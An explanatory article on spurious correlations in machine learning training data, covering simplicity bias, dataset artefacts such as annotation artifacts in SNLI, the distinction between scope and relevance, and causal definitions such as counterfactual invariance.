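# Irrelevant and Non-Generalisable Correlations in Training Data: How They Differ and How to Tell Them Apart

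## What is a spurious correlation, and why do trained models use it?

In machine learning, a correlation between a property of the inputs and the correct answers is called spurious if a model should not rely on it. A common example is a model that distinguishes cows from camels by the ground they stand on. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the ground usually predicts the animal, but it is misleading when a cow is on a beach. Researchers use "spurious" for several different faults, but models come to depend on such cues in much the same way in each case.

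A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can detect, such as a word, a patch of colour or a mark left by a scanner. The *label* is the correct answer for that input, here "cow" or "camel". To train a model, a developer supplies many labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise its average error on them. Nothing in this procedure specifies which features the model should use. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

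### The statistical sense and the looser one

Statisticians used the term "spurious correlation" long before anyone trained a neural network. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with developing the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used over the following century. Both men worried about misleading correlations. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Moneda, 2021) traces how the idea developed from their work. Pearson called a correlation spurious when no causal relationship lay behind it. In 1926, Yule wrote about pairs of time series that move together by chance over a short period but would stop doing so in a longer record. Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that the problem needed a precise definition of causality, and examined whether the relation between two variables persists once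 a third is included in the analysis.

That third variable is often a *confounder*, a common cause of the other two. Ice cream sales and crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Such a case is usually distinguished from a causal one by imagining an *intervention*, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Closing the ice cream stalls would not change the crime rate, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense.

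A correlation of this kind can still be dependable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, and changing the tide would not change the light. Yet someone might predict the tides fairly well from the brightness of the night sky, this year and next.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term more loosely. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe correlations as spurious because they tend to change when real-world data change. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found that 126 explained spuriousness in terms of a failure to generalise, and only 12 in terms of causality. The correlation between cows and grass is spurious in both senses, because a cow on sand is still a cow, and the grass may well be missing from another collection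 of photographs.

### Cows and camels in numbers

The usual form of the cow-and-camel problem comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. For each animal, 475 photographs show it on its usual ground (grass for cows, sand for camels) and 25 show it on the other. A model could classify the photographs using a rule based only on the ground. It could also use a rule based on the animal's shape. Because some animals are distant or half hidden, the shape rule is right 90% of the time, whatever the ground.

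| Photographs | Number | Background rule right | Shape cue right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, usual ground | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Training set, other ground | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Training set, all | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |
| New set, grounds evenly mixed | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 900 (90%) |

A procedure that minimises average error selects the background rule because it makes fewer errors than the shape rule on the training photographs. Even a model that could use both cues would do best to follow the background every time, because on the 140 photographs where the cues disagree, the background is right on 95 and the shape on 45. The background rule fails on all 50 exceptions, but they lower its accuracy by only five percentage points. It stays ahead as long as more than 90% of the photographs show the usual background, but does no better than chance in the evenly mixed set.

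### What a held-out test set can and cannot detect

Developers normally check a model by shuffling all the data, keeping a portion out of training as a *held-out test set*, and measuring accuracy on that portion. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that uses the background rule. A random 200 photographs from the same source would contain about 190 on the usual ground and 10 on the other, so the rule would again score about 95%.

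Exposing the rule requires data from a different *environment*, a setting with its own data distribution, such as another country, hospital or year. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of cow photographs from two countries, with pasture in 80% of one set and 90% of the other. The discrepancy suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs removes this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, did something similar when they mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets.

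They also give a small model in which the effect is exact. A quantity X₁ causes Y, the thing to predict, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of σ² differs between environments. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone finds a weight of 1 in all of them. A regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), so X₂ gets about 0.91 where σ² is 10 and about 0.95 where σ² is 20. Where σ² is 10, adding X₂ cuts the mean squared error from 10 to about 0.91. But if an intervention sets X₂ to a million, the predictions of the regression on both variables become badly wrong, while those of the regression on X₁ alone don't change. Moneda notes that ordinary validation on a random portion of the pooled data would not reveal this problem.

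Testing a model only in familiar places can greatly underestimate its error rate elsewhere. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten places in the American Southwest, using images from even-numbered days. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures taken at the same places on odd-numbered days, but 41% of those from nine new places, although the overall mix of species was similar. Scenery probably does not explain the whole difference. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new places was still more than double, and the cameras also differed in lighting, type and angle.

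### Simplicity bias

In the cow-and-camel counts, the background is the more accurate cue. Neural networks often use the easier cue even when it isn't more accurate, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as a preference for simple functions that exists even before training.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which Harshay Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one input. In one class a handwritten 0 sat next to a photograph of a car, and in the other a handwritten 1 sat next to a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained relied wholly on the digit. Swapping the vehicle had no effect, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped. Information about the vehicle may not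 be entirely lost, though. The 2026 paper reports that isolating the top-ranked components in its analysis yields networks that do use the vehicle.

Models can even favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label more accurately. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They built artificial datasets with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a second feature that was right less often but had a larger magnitude in the input. Networks relied on the second feature when its magnitude was large enough. Since some use of a correlated cue can be statistically optimal, they counted only reliance beyond that of the best possible classifier. Linear models showed little of this excess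 reliance, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

The same researchers then drew a circle and a square in each image and used the colour of each shape as one of the two features. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, a standard image network relied more on the circle's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. This may partly explain why networks rely so heavily on backgrounds when classifying animals, since the background usually fills more of the image than the animal.

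For a linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines signal strength and frequency in one condition. β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious signals, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious signal agrees with the label. The model learns something different about the exceptions, where the spurious signal disagrees with the label, once β_s(2α − 1) exceeds β_c. With 95% agreement, as in the cow photographs, the spurious signal needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core signal to meet this condition, even though the core signal is never wrong in this toy setting.

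More data sometimes cures the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate model p costs

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of examples, and D(p) the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions require. When N is small the first term dominates and a crude shortcut is cheapest. As N grows, a more complicated but more accurate model pays for itself. They tested this on digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark, and across their configurations the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size. The watermarks revealed which environment an image came from, but a network had to memorise many patterns to exploit them. With enough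 data the networks did so, and moved away from the digit's shape again.

So more data fixes the problem only if the core feature is the better predictor. In the cow-and-camel counts, the background predicts better, so adding ten thousand photographs with the same mix of backgrounds would not train a model to stop using it.

Many researchers credit simplicity bias with helping networks generalise at all, and whether it hurts depends on which feature is the simple one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training algorithm, with Muon, a newer one that learns features more evenly. On digit images with an added spurious pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright.

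### When the spurious feature lowers test error

In the cow example, the background rule outperformed the shape cue because the shape cue was unreliable. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that a learner can still use a spurious feature such as the background even when the core feature contains all the information about the label.

In their setting, each input combines a core feature (say, a boat) with a spurious one (the blue background). The label depends only on the core feature, apart from random noise, but the two features are correlated. The model is a linear regression with a ridge penalty, a term of strength λ that discourages large weights. To measure how much the model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and compute the covariance C between the original label and the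 model's new output. C is zero if the model ignores the background.

Without a penalty, and with enough examples to determine the weights, C is zero on average. But some penalty usually improves predictions on new data because it reduces the influence of noise. The penalty also shrinks the weights on the core feature, and the model can partly compensate by using a correlated background. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the core feature's covariance and with enough data for the number of dimensions, the λ with the lowest error on data from the training distribution lies in a range where C is positive and increasing with λ. A developer who follows good practice and tunes λ on a held-out set would therefore get a model that uses the background.

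Relying on the background causes errors when the two halves vary independently, as they do in the evenly mixed cow photographs. If labels and outputs are scaled to a mean square of one, the expected squared error is then at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This lower bound is zero when the model does not rely on the background (C = 0), about 0.27 when C is 0.5, and 0.8 when C is 0.8.

The proofs for linear regression assume Gaussian data, but the pattern also appeared in real images. Bombari and Mondelli took 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks and altered the backgrounds to make their regularities easier or harder to learn. When the backgrounds were easier to learn, the trained model relied on them more and had lower error on test pictures from the same source. Setting the penalty λ to zero doesn't solve the problem for larger models. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a certain kind of model with far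 more parameters than examples behaves like a linear regression with a positive penalty, even when its developer has specified none. A small neural network they trained without a penalty still relied on the spurious feature.

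## How does an artefact of one dataset differ from a correlation that also holds in the world?

Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, so a fresh set of photographs would probably show the same correlation. Many other correlations in training data disappear when someone collects the data differently. Researchers call both kinds spurious, but there are two separate questions to ask about a correlation. The first is whether it persists outside the dataset, among the inputs the model will receive in use (*scope*), and the second is whether the correct label depends on the feature (*relevance*). Researchers have several formal accounts of this dependence, but a rough test is whether the correct label would change if the feature changed and nothing else did.

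An answer about scope does not settle relevance, so all four combinations occur:

| | Correlation persists outside the dataset | Correlation changes or disappears elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Label does not depend on the feature | Grass behind an animal, as a sign of a cow | The word "cat", as a sign of contradiction in a text-inference dataset |
| Label depends on the feature | "Amazing", as a sign of a favourable review | "Soft", as a sign of approval or disapproval in online comments |

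The "cat" correlation is a *dataset artefact*, created by how people collected, sampled, pooled or labelled the data and absent from the population in which the model will work. The grass correlation does hold in that population, but it is *incidental* because changing the background from grass to sand would not change whether the animal is a cow.

### How "cat" came to signal contradiction

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid online workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each type for each caption. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that a simple text classifier labelled 67% of the hypotheses correctly without access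 to the premises. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%.

To find the words that gave the labels away, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

This value is zero when the word and the class are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Cat" had one of the five highest values for contradiction and appeared in 1.3% of the contradicting hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think this is because many of the original photographs showed dogs. A worker who needed a false statement about a dog could simply call it a cat.

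Nothing about cats makes one sentence contradict another. The correlation between "cat" and contradiction also seems to be specific to SNLI. In MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from many genres, the five words most strongly associated with contradiction were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "none". "Cat" is not among them, though it could still have a weaker link to contradiction in that dataset.

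Negation words are a less obvious case. They ranked high in both datasets, but this is weak evidence that the correlation holds generally, because workers wrote the hypotheses in both, following much the same instructions. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, instead produced hypotheses by merging a question and an answer into a statement. "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" became "Liz called Taylor". The source passage entailed the hypothesis only if the answer was correct. In 2,000 pairs built from questions about films, negation words were no longer among the strongest signs that a hypothesis did not follow. This suggests that much of the correlation came from the workers' habits, although the comparison is imperfect because these pairs do not separate contradictions from hypotheses that the passage leaves open.

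Yet negation matters to the label, since adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis will usually make it a contradiction. "Not" is a *context-dependent feature*, meaning that a model needs it to determine the label but can't determine the label from it alone. So a dataset can contain an artificial correlation between a label and a feature that is relevant to that label.

### Relevant features whose meaning changes

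A relevant feature, such as the word "soft", can have opposite meanings for sentiment in two places. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimated how positive or negative common words were in each of the 250 largest communities on the discussion site Reddit. They started with a few words of known sentiment, such as "love" and "hate", linked words that people used in similar contexts, and let the scores spread along the links. "Soft" scored as negative in a sports forum and positive in a forum on women's perspectives. Among the strongly positive or negative words that these two forums shared, the rank correlation between the forums' scores was only 0.41, where 1 would mean an identical order.

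The sentiment of words also changes with time. Hamilton and colleagues applied the same method to 150 years of American English and found that more than 5% of positive or negative words had completely switched from one to the other. "Terrific", for example, was once strongly negative. These scores are estimated from the words that appear near each word, not from asking readers in each forum or decade what they thought it conveyed.

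A model trained on the sports forum would correctly treat "soft" as a criticism there. It would then misclassify comments in the other forum, even though the sentiment does depend on that word. Failure in a new setting is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) nonetheless treats a correlation as potentially spurious if it differs greatly across the training, validation and test portions of a dataset. In one traffic dataset, the correlation between traffic and hourly rainfall changed more across these portions than the correlation between traffic and cloud cover. But rain plausibly affects traffic, and its effect could vary with the season or the time of day.

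### Which world, and when?

Whether a correlation "holds in the world" depends on the population, the place and the date, as dairy farming shows for cows and grass. In 2019, an estimated 95–100% of dairy cows in Ireland had access to pasture, but fewer than 25% did in Denmark, Poland and Greece (Smid, Weary and von Keyserlingk, 2020, *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*). Pasture farming was once normal in the United States, but by 2013 it was the main system for fewer than 3% of lactating cows, although about 20% had some access to pasture. The season matters even in Ireland, where cows have access to pasture for an average of 229 days a year, according to *Welfare of dairy cows*.

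Denmark changed quickly. *The Prospect of Market-Driven Improvements in Animal Welfare* reports that 67% of conventional dairy cows grazed in 2003 and cites a forecast of 15% for 2015. To see what this could do to a classifier, suppose that half the animals in a set of farm photographs are dairy cows. The other half belong to a species that is on grass in 20% of its pictures. Suppose also, generously, that every cow with access to grass is standing on it. If a share g of the cows have access, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow is

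g / (g + 0.2)

This gives 77% for the 2003 share and 43% for the 2015 forecast. Grass would have gone from a good sign of a cow to a weak sign of the other species, even though the features that make an animal a cow stayed the same.

Photographs are not a random sample of cows. Beery and colleagues note that human photographers favour well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject in the centre. They probably also prefer a cow on a hillside to one in a barn, so an online collection could show grass behind most cows even in a country that keeps most of them indoors. This correlation holds in the population that matters for a model that sorts pictures people post online, but for a model that monitors cows in Danish barns it is an artefact of where the training pictures came from. Hospital data are a similar borderline case, since a scanner mark can correlate with disease across the pooled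 records of several real hospitals but not within any one of them.

Facts about the world can also become outdated. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" The sensible answer was Joe Biden when the paper was written, but it is Donald Trump if the question is about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of the television series *The West Wing*. A model that learned to answer "Biden" from 2022 text had learned something true, and the answer later became wrong even though the data collection was not at fault.

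### Three definitions from language research

Schwartz and Stanovsky found that researchers on language models were using "spurious correlation" in three ways:

- *Ingenuine*: the feature correlates with the label for no apparent reason, often because of how people annotated the data.
- *Ungeneralizable*: the feature works for particular examples but does not hold in new contexts.
- *Every-word*: any correlation between a single word and a label counts as spurious.

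The "ingenuine" definition fits "cat" well, but it requires judging what counts as a good reason, and people may disagree over whether "not" is a genuine sign of contradiction. The "ungeneralizable" definition avoids that judgement by considering only where the correlation holds. However, it does not specify how strong a correlation must be, or how badly it must fail elsewhere, to count as spurious.

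Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a word can meet the "ungeneralizable" definition but not the "ingenuine" one. "Amazing" is a genuine sign of a favourable review because people use it to express approval, but a model that relies on it will misread "not amazing" and sarcastic uses.

The "every-word" definition comes from work by Matt Gardner and colleagues in 2021. They argued that negation or sarcasm can reverse the effect of any word. On their account, a dataset is free of such correlations only if, for every word xᵢ and every label y in the set of labels Y,

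p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / |Y|

With two labels, each word must appear equally often with both. "Amazing" then counts as spurious just as "cat" does.

Schwartz and Stanovsky show that this reasoning, which rules out any feature that could ever mislead a model, eventually rules out every feature. Suppose a dataset has four training texts, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the dataset meets the condition. But a model could memorise the four phrases and then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good". Preventing this requires balancing pairs of words as well, and the same argument then applies to longer phrases. If the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn from.

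More recent papers still differ in what they define. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses relevance: a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a "spurious correlation or data artifact" as an attribute a and a label y for which, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

This formula contains no information about any other population, so it cannot distinguish an artefact from a correlation that holds elsewhere. Taken literally, it would even cover the shape of a cow. *UNMASK* uses it to find candidates, then tests which of them a classifier relies on.

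*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the *Clever Hans Mirage* survey, combined the two questions by describing spurious features as non-essential and their correlations as likely to change. Its formal definition also called such a feature "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) objected that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one. The objection is sound for the training data, but a feature that predicts every label there may predict nothing in another population. A definition therefore has to specify where the feature is non-predictive.

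Steinmann and colleagues also draw a distinction similar to the one between incidental correlations and artefacts. They call a correlation "world-induced" if it exists in the true distribution of observations and "sampling-induced" if the collection process created it. In their example of bird photographs, the link between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced, because waterbirds do appear over water more often than landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the link with the signature would be sampling-induced. They apply both terms only to features that are irrelevant to the task, so a term like "soft" does not fit their scheme.

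### What researchers mean in practice

To collect their 287 papers, Bell and Wang searched an academic database for mentions of spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and found 713 papers. From a random sample of 200 they kept 49 relevant papers, and they added 16 more from the bibliographies. Both of them read these 65 papers and agreed on a set of categories. They then worked through the remaining 513 search results with a research assistant, which added the other 222 papers. Apart from a few causal definitions, they found four reasons for objecting to a correlation:

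| Reason | What researchers expect of a model | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | It should use correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | It should use correlations that bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | It should avoid socially or ethically harmful correlations | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | It should use the correlations a person would use | 53 (18%) |
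| Causal definition | It should use causal relationships | 12 (4%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper could give several reasons. They are based on what authors wrote, which may differ from how they work, and other search terms might have produced different percentages.

Few definitions are causal, which matters because causality alone does not separate an artefact from a dependable correlation. Bell and Wang contrast the stable link between tides and moonlight with a correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution that arises by chance in one sample and disappears in a new one. A statistician would call both spurious, but someone making predictions needs to know which will last.

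Generalizability corresponds to scope, meaning whether a correlation holds beyond one dataset. Harmfulness and human-likeness are separate concerns. Most nurses in the world are women, and most chief executives of large American companies are men. Bell and Wang note that an image generator that reproduces these patterns would reflect stable facts but could still reinforce stereotypes. A medical model that relied on a relevant and reliable sign of disease unknown to any doctor would fail the requirement of human-likeness.

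Using one name for several faults may make methods harder to compare. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another. They also concluded that some benchmarks were not meaningful measures of performance, so poor design probably contributes to these differences, but the benchmarks may also pose different problems.

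### Does the developer's intent decide?

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on who is judging, and usually reflects the intentions of developers or users more than a property of the data. A small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supports part of this. A network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could succeed by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and the network learned to use position. Most people would have wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training data indicated that.

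When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, the network failed. That result does not depend on what anyone intended, although whether the failure matters does.

One way to test Bell and Wang's conclusion is to change the purpose but keep the same data, as Steinmann and colleagues do with the bird photographs. If the task were to classify the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious. The relevant and spurious features would be reversed because the label would mean something different, even though the proportion of waterbirds photographed over water would stay the same.

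*idSCD* (2026) uses artefacts to test whether a particular dataset was part of a model's training data. It treats the full pattern of correlations between keywords and labels as a fingerprint of the dataset. An artefact like "cat" is valuable evidence in this test because it is peculiar to one dataset, so its usefulness here doesn't mean that the correlation holds elsewhere.

So Bell and Wang are right that calling a correlation spurious involves a purpose. Developers choose what the label means, which population the model should work in, and which errors or harms they will accept. Once they have made the first two choices, scope and relevance are largely factual questions. Scope can be checked by measuring the correlation in data from the chosen population. Relevance, meaning whether changing the feature would change the label, follows from the label's meaning and facts about the world.

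Whether a particular model uses the feature is a separate factual question. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, examined classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They call a feature correlated when it often accompanies an object without implying the object's presence, spurious when a classifier uses it, and harmful when it can trigger the label by itself. A bird feeder was visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". A classifier trained on data with the same correlation could still ignore the feeder.

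The population is often the hardest part to specify precisely. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely state the distributions to which a model should generalise. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so requiring unlimited generalisation would make all correlations spurious. Requiring robustness to "natural" shifts is vaguer. It might mean robustness to photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation could hold in one but not the other. A developer who doesn't know where people will use a model can't give a single answer about how widely a correlation holds, but can still measure it in each of the likely places.

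## What does it mean for a label to depend on a feature?

Under the rough test used so far, a feature is relevant if changing it and nothing else would change the correct label. This test is easy to apply to the grass behind a cow but harder to apply to language. Removing "not" from a sentence can reverse its label, yet nobody could work out the label from "not" alone. Some researchers have tried to settle such cases by looking only at correlations, and others by imagining changes to individual examples. These approaches often lead to different conclusions about the same word.

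### When every informative word counts as spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the "every-word" definition, under which any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious because context can reverse the word's effect. For example, most film reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable, which Gardner and colleagues attribute to how often people choose the word in favourable reviews. A model could exploit that frequency without learning how words combine into meaning. They call a task with no correlations between single words and labels a *competency problem*.

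Under this definition, very small imbalances count. To find them in SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset in which "cat" signals contradiction, they computed for each word

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and p₀ is 1/3 because there are three labels. They used a strict threshold to allow for testing 28,000 words. Even so, a word that occurs 10,000 times would exceed it once about 36% of its occurrences had the same label. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

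Gardner and colleagues concede that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They object only if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. So their rule is better suited to designing tests of language understanding than to deciding which words a label depends on.

### A toy grammar where correlation and dependence separate

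In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects to treating all these correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with favourable reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

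Eisenstein makes the difference precise with a small grammar. Each sentence has a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. But the grammar chooses topic and sentiment together, with probabilities that depend on a number α between −1 and 1:

| Topic | Sentiment | Probability | When α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
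| Sushi | Negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Pizza | Negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |
| Sushi | Positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |

When α is 0.6, half the sentences are about pizza, and 0.4/0.5 = 80% of those are positive. Now suppose someone changes the topic of every sentence to pizza and leaves the other words alone. "The sushi was disappointing" becomes "the pizza was disappointing", which is still negative. All the sentences are now about pizza, and 0.4 + 0.1 = 50% of them are positive, the same share as in the whole original collection. So the label does not depend on "pizza", even though "pizza" predicts it in the original collection.

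Negation shows that the opposite can also happen. In Eisenstein's grammar, a positive sentence pairs a plain verb with a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊. Otherwise it pairs a negated verb with an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence pairs a plain verb with an unfavourable adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a favourable one. Three choices of these probabilities give very different correlations:

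| β₊ | β₋ | Share positive, given a negated verb | Share positive, given a favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In every row, adding or removing the negation reverses the sentiment, and so does switching the adjective between favourable and unfavourable. The label therefore depends on both words, even in the last row, where it doesn't correlate with either word alone.

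The first row is closer to ordinary writing, where "delicious" is a good predictor partly because negation is rare. Eisenstein points out that such an imbalance need not reflect any bias. Gardner and colleagues' condition would hold for the whole grammar only if α were exactly 0 and both β values were exactly 1/2, and a richer grammar would need many more such coincidences. Nearly every word in a real dataset will therefore violate this condition, whether or not it matters to the label.

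Eisenstein still considers the rule useful when combined with a causal test. The correlations most worth removing are those between a label and a word that the label does not depend on, such as "pizza". But neither test explains why researchers should distrust negation more than adjectives, since the two play parallel roles in the grammar. Eisenstein suggests that comparing many tasks might provide a reason, if each feature should directly inform only a few labels.

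### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide a formal definition that fits the pizza case. Let Z be a property that should not affect a prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, for all values z and z′,

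f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

A sentiment model should give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Eisenstein applies the same idea to the correct label rather than the model's output, and this version defines relevance. The correct label can stay the same when the cuisine changes, even if the output of a model trained on the reviews does not.

This equation applies to each example separately, and averages can hide changes in individual labels. In the evenly balanced grammar, half the sentences would be positive if every verb were negated, and half would be positive if none were. The average effect of negation is therefore zero, as it is for pizza, even though changing a sentence's verb always changes its label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an abstract example in which changing a binary feature always reverses the outcome but leaves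 the outcome's distribution at 50–50. An experimenter therefore has to compare each text with its own edited version, not only compare the totals.

Holding everything else fixed is also harder than it sounds. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a model uses the text of a product review to predict how many readers will vote the review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. A very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers would find more helpful. If the reviewer had been less enthusiastic, the review might have been shorter and received fewer votes.

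A model that is invariant to sentiment in this sense must also ignore length to the extent that sentiment affects it, even if length predicts helpfulness everywhere. Replacing "great" with "bad" in a finished review leaves the length unchanged, so this edit tests for a different kind of dependence. Veitch and colleagues say that analysts must judge for their own application whether a link like the one through length is spurious.

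### When the label comes before the text

Imagining a change to the input works less well as a test of dependence when the label came first. For SNLI and MultiNLI, workers received an instruction such as "write a contradiction" and then wrote a sentence to fit it. Editing the sentence afterwards would not change the instruction, so on a literal reading the label would depend on none of the words. Medical images raise the same problem, since erasing a shadow from a scan does not change whether the patient has the disease.

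One solution is to define the label as whatever a careful annotator would assign. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, assume that annotators label each image solely by looking at it. Someone could then test whether the label depends on a feature by editing the image and asking an annotator to label it again. For labels that cause the text, Eisenstein mentions the option of asking instead whether the feature would have been different if the label had been. For instance, a lung disease can change the shadow on a scan, but not the hospital's identifying mark.

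The reversed question suits medical images better than it suits SNLI. If a worker had received a different instruction, they would probably have been less likely to write "cat", so the word would appear to have a causal link to the label, but that link comes from the workers' habits. Asking an annotator to judge the edited sentence is a better test for labelled text.

### Necessary and sufficient features

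Counterfactual invariance is all or nothing, but dependence can be a matter of degree. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measure it with two probabilities that Judea Pearl had defined for causes in general:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among examples with feature x and label y, the probability that the label would change if something else replaced x.
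- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among examples with neither x nor y, the probability that adding x would change the label to y.

Other fields use these quantities too. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) explains that epidemiologists and courts want to know how likely it is that a person who was exposed to something and became ill would have stayed well without the exposure. This probability is the PN of the exposure for the illness.

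The word "Titanic" in film reviews might correlate with praise because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films. Replacing it with the name of another film normally leaves the sentiment unchanged, and so does adding it to a review, so its probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both about zero. Exceptions include a review that praises a different film by comparing it to *Titanic*.

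The word "not", by contrast, has a high PN for contradiction. Joshi and colleagues pair a premise about a differential that "compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. The PS of "not" is lower, because adding it often fails to create a contradiction. For example, a premise that says only that a man is walking doesn't contradict the hypothesis that he is a doctor, or the hypothesis that he is not a doctor.

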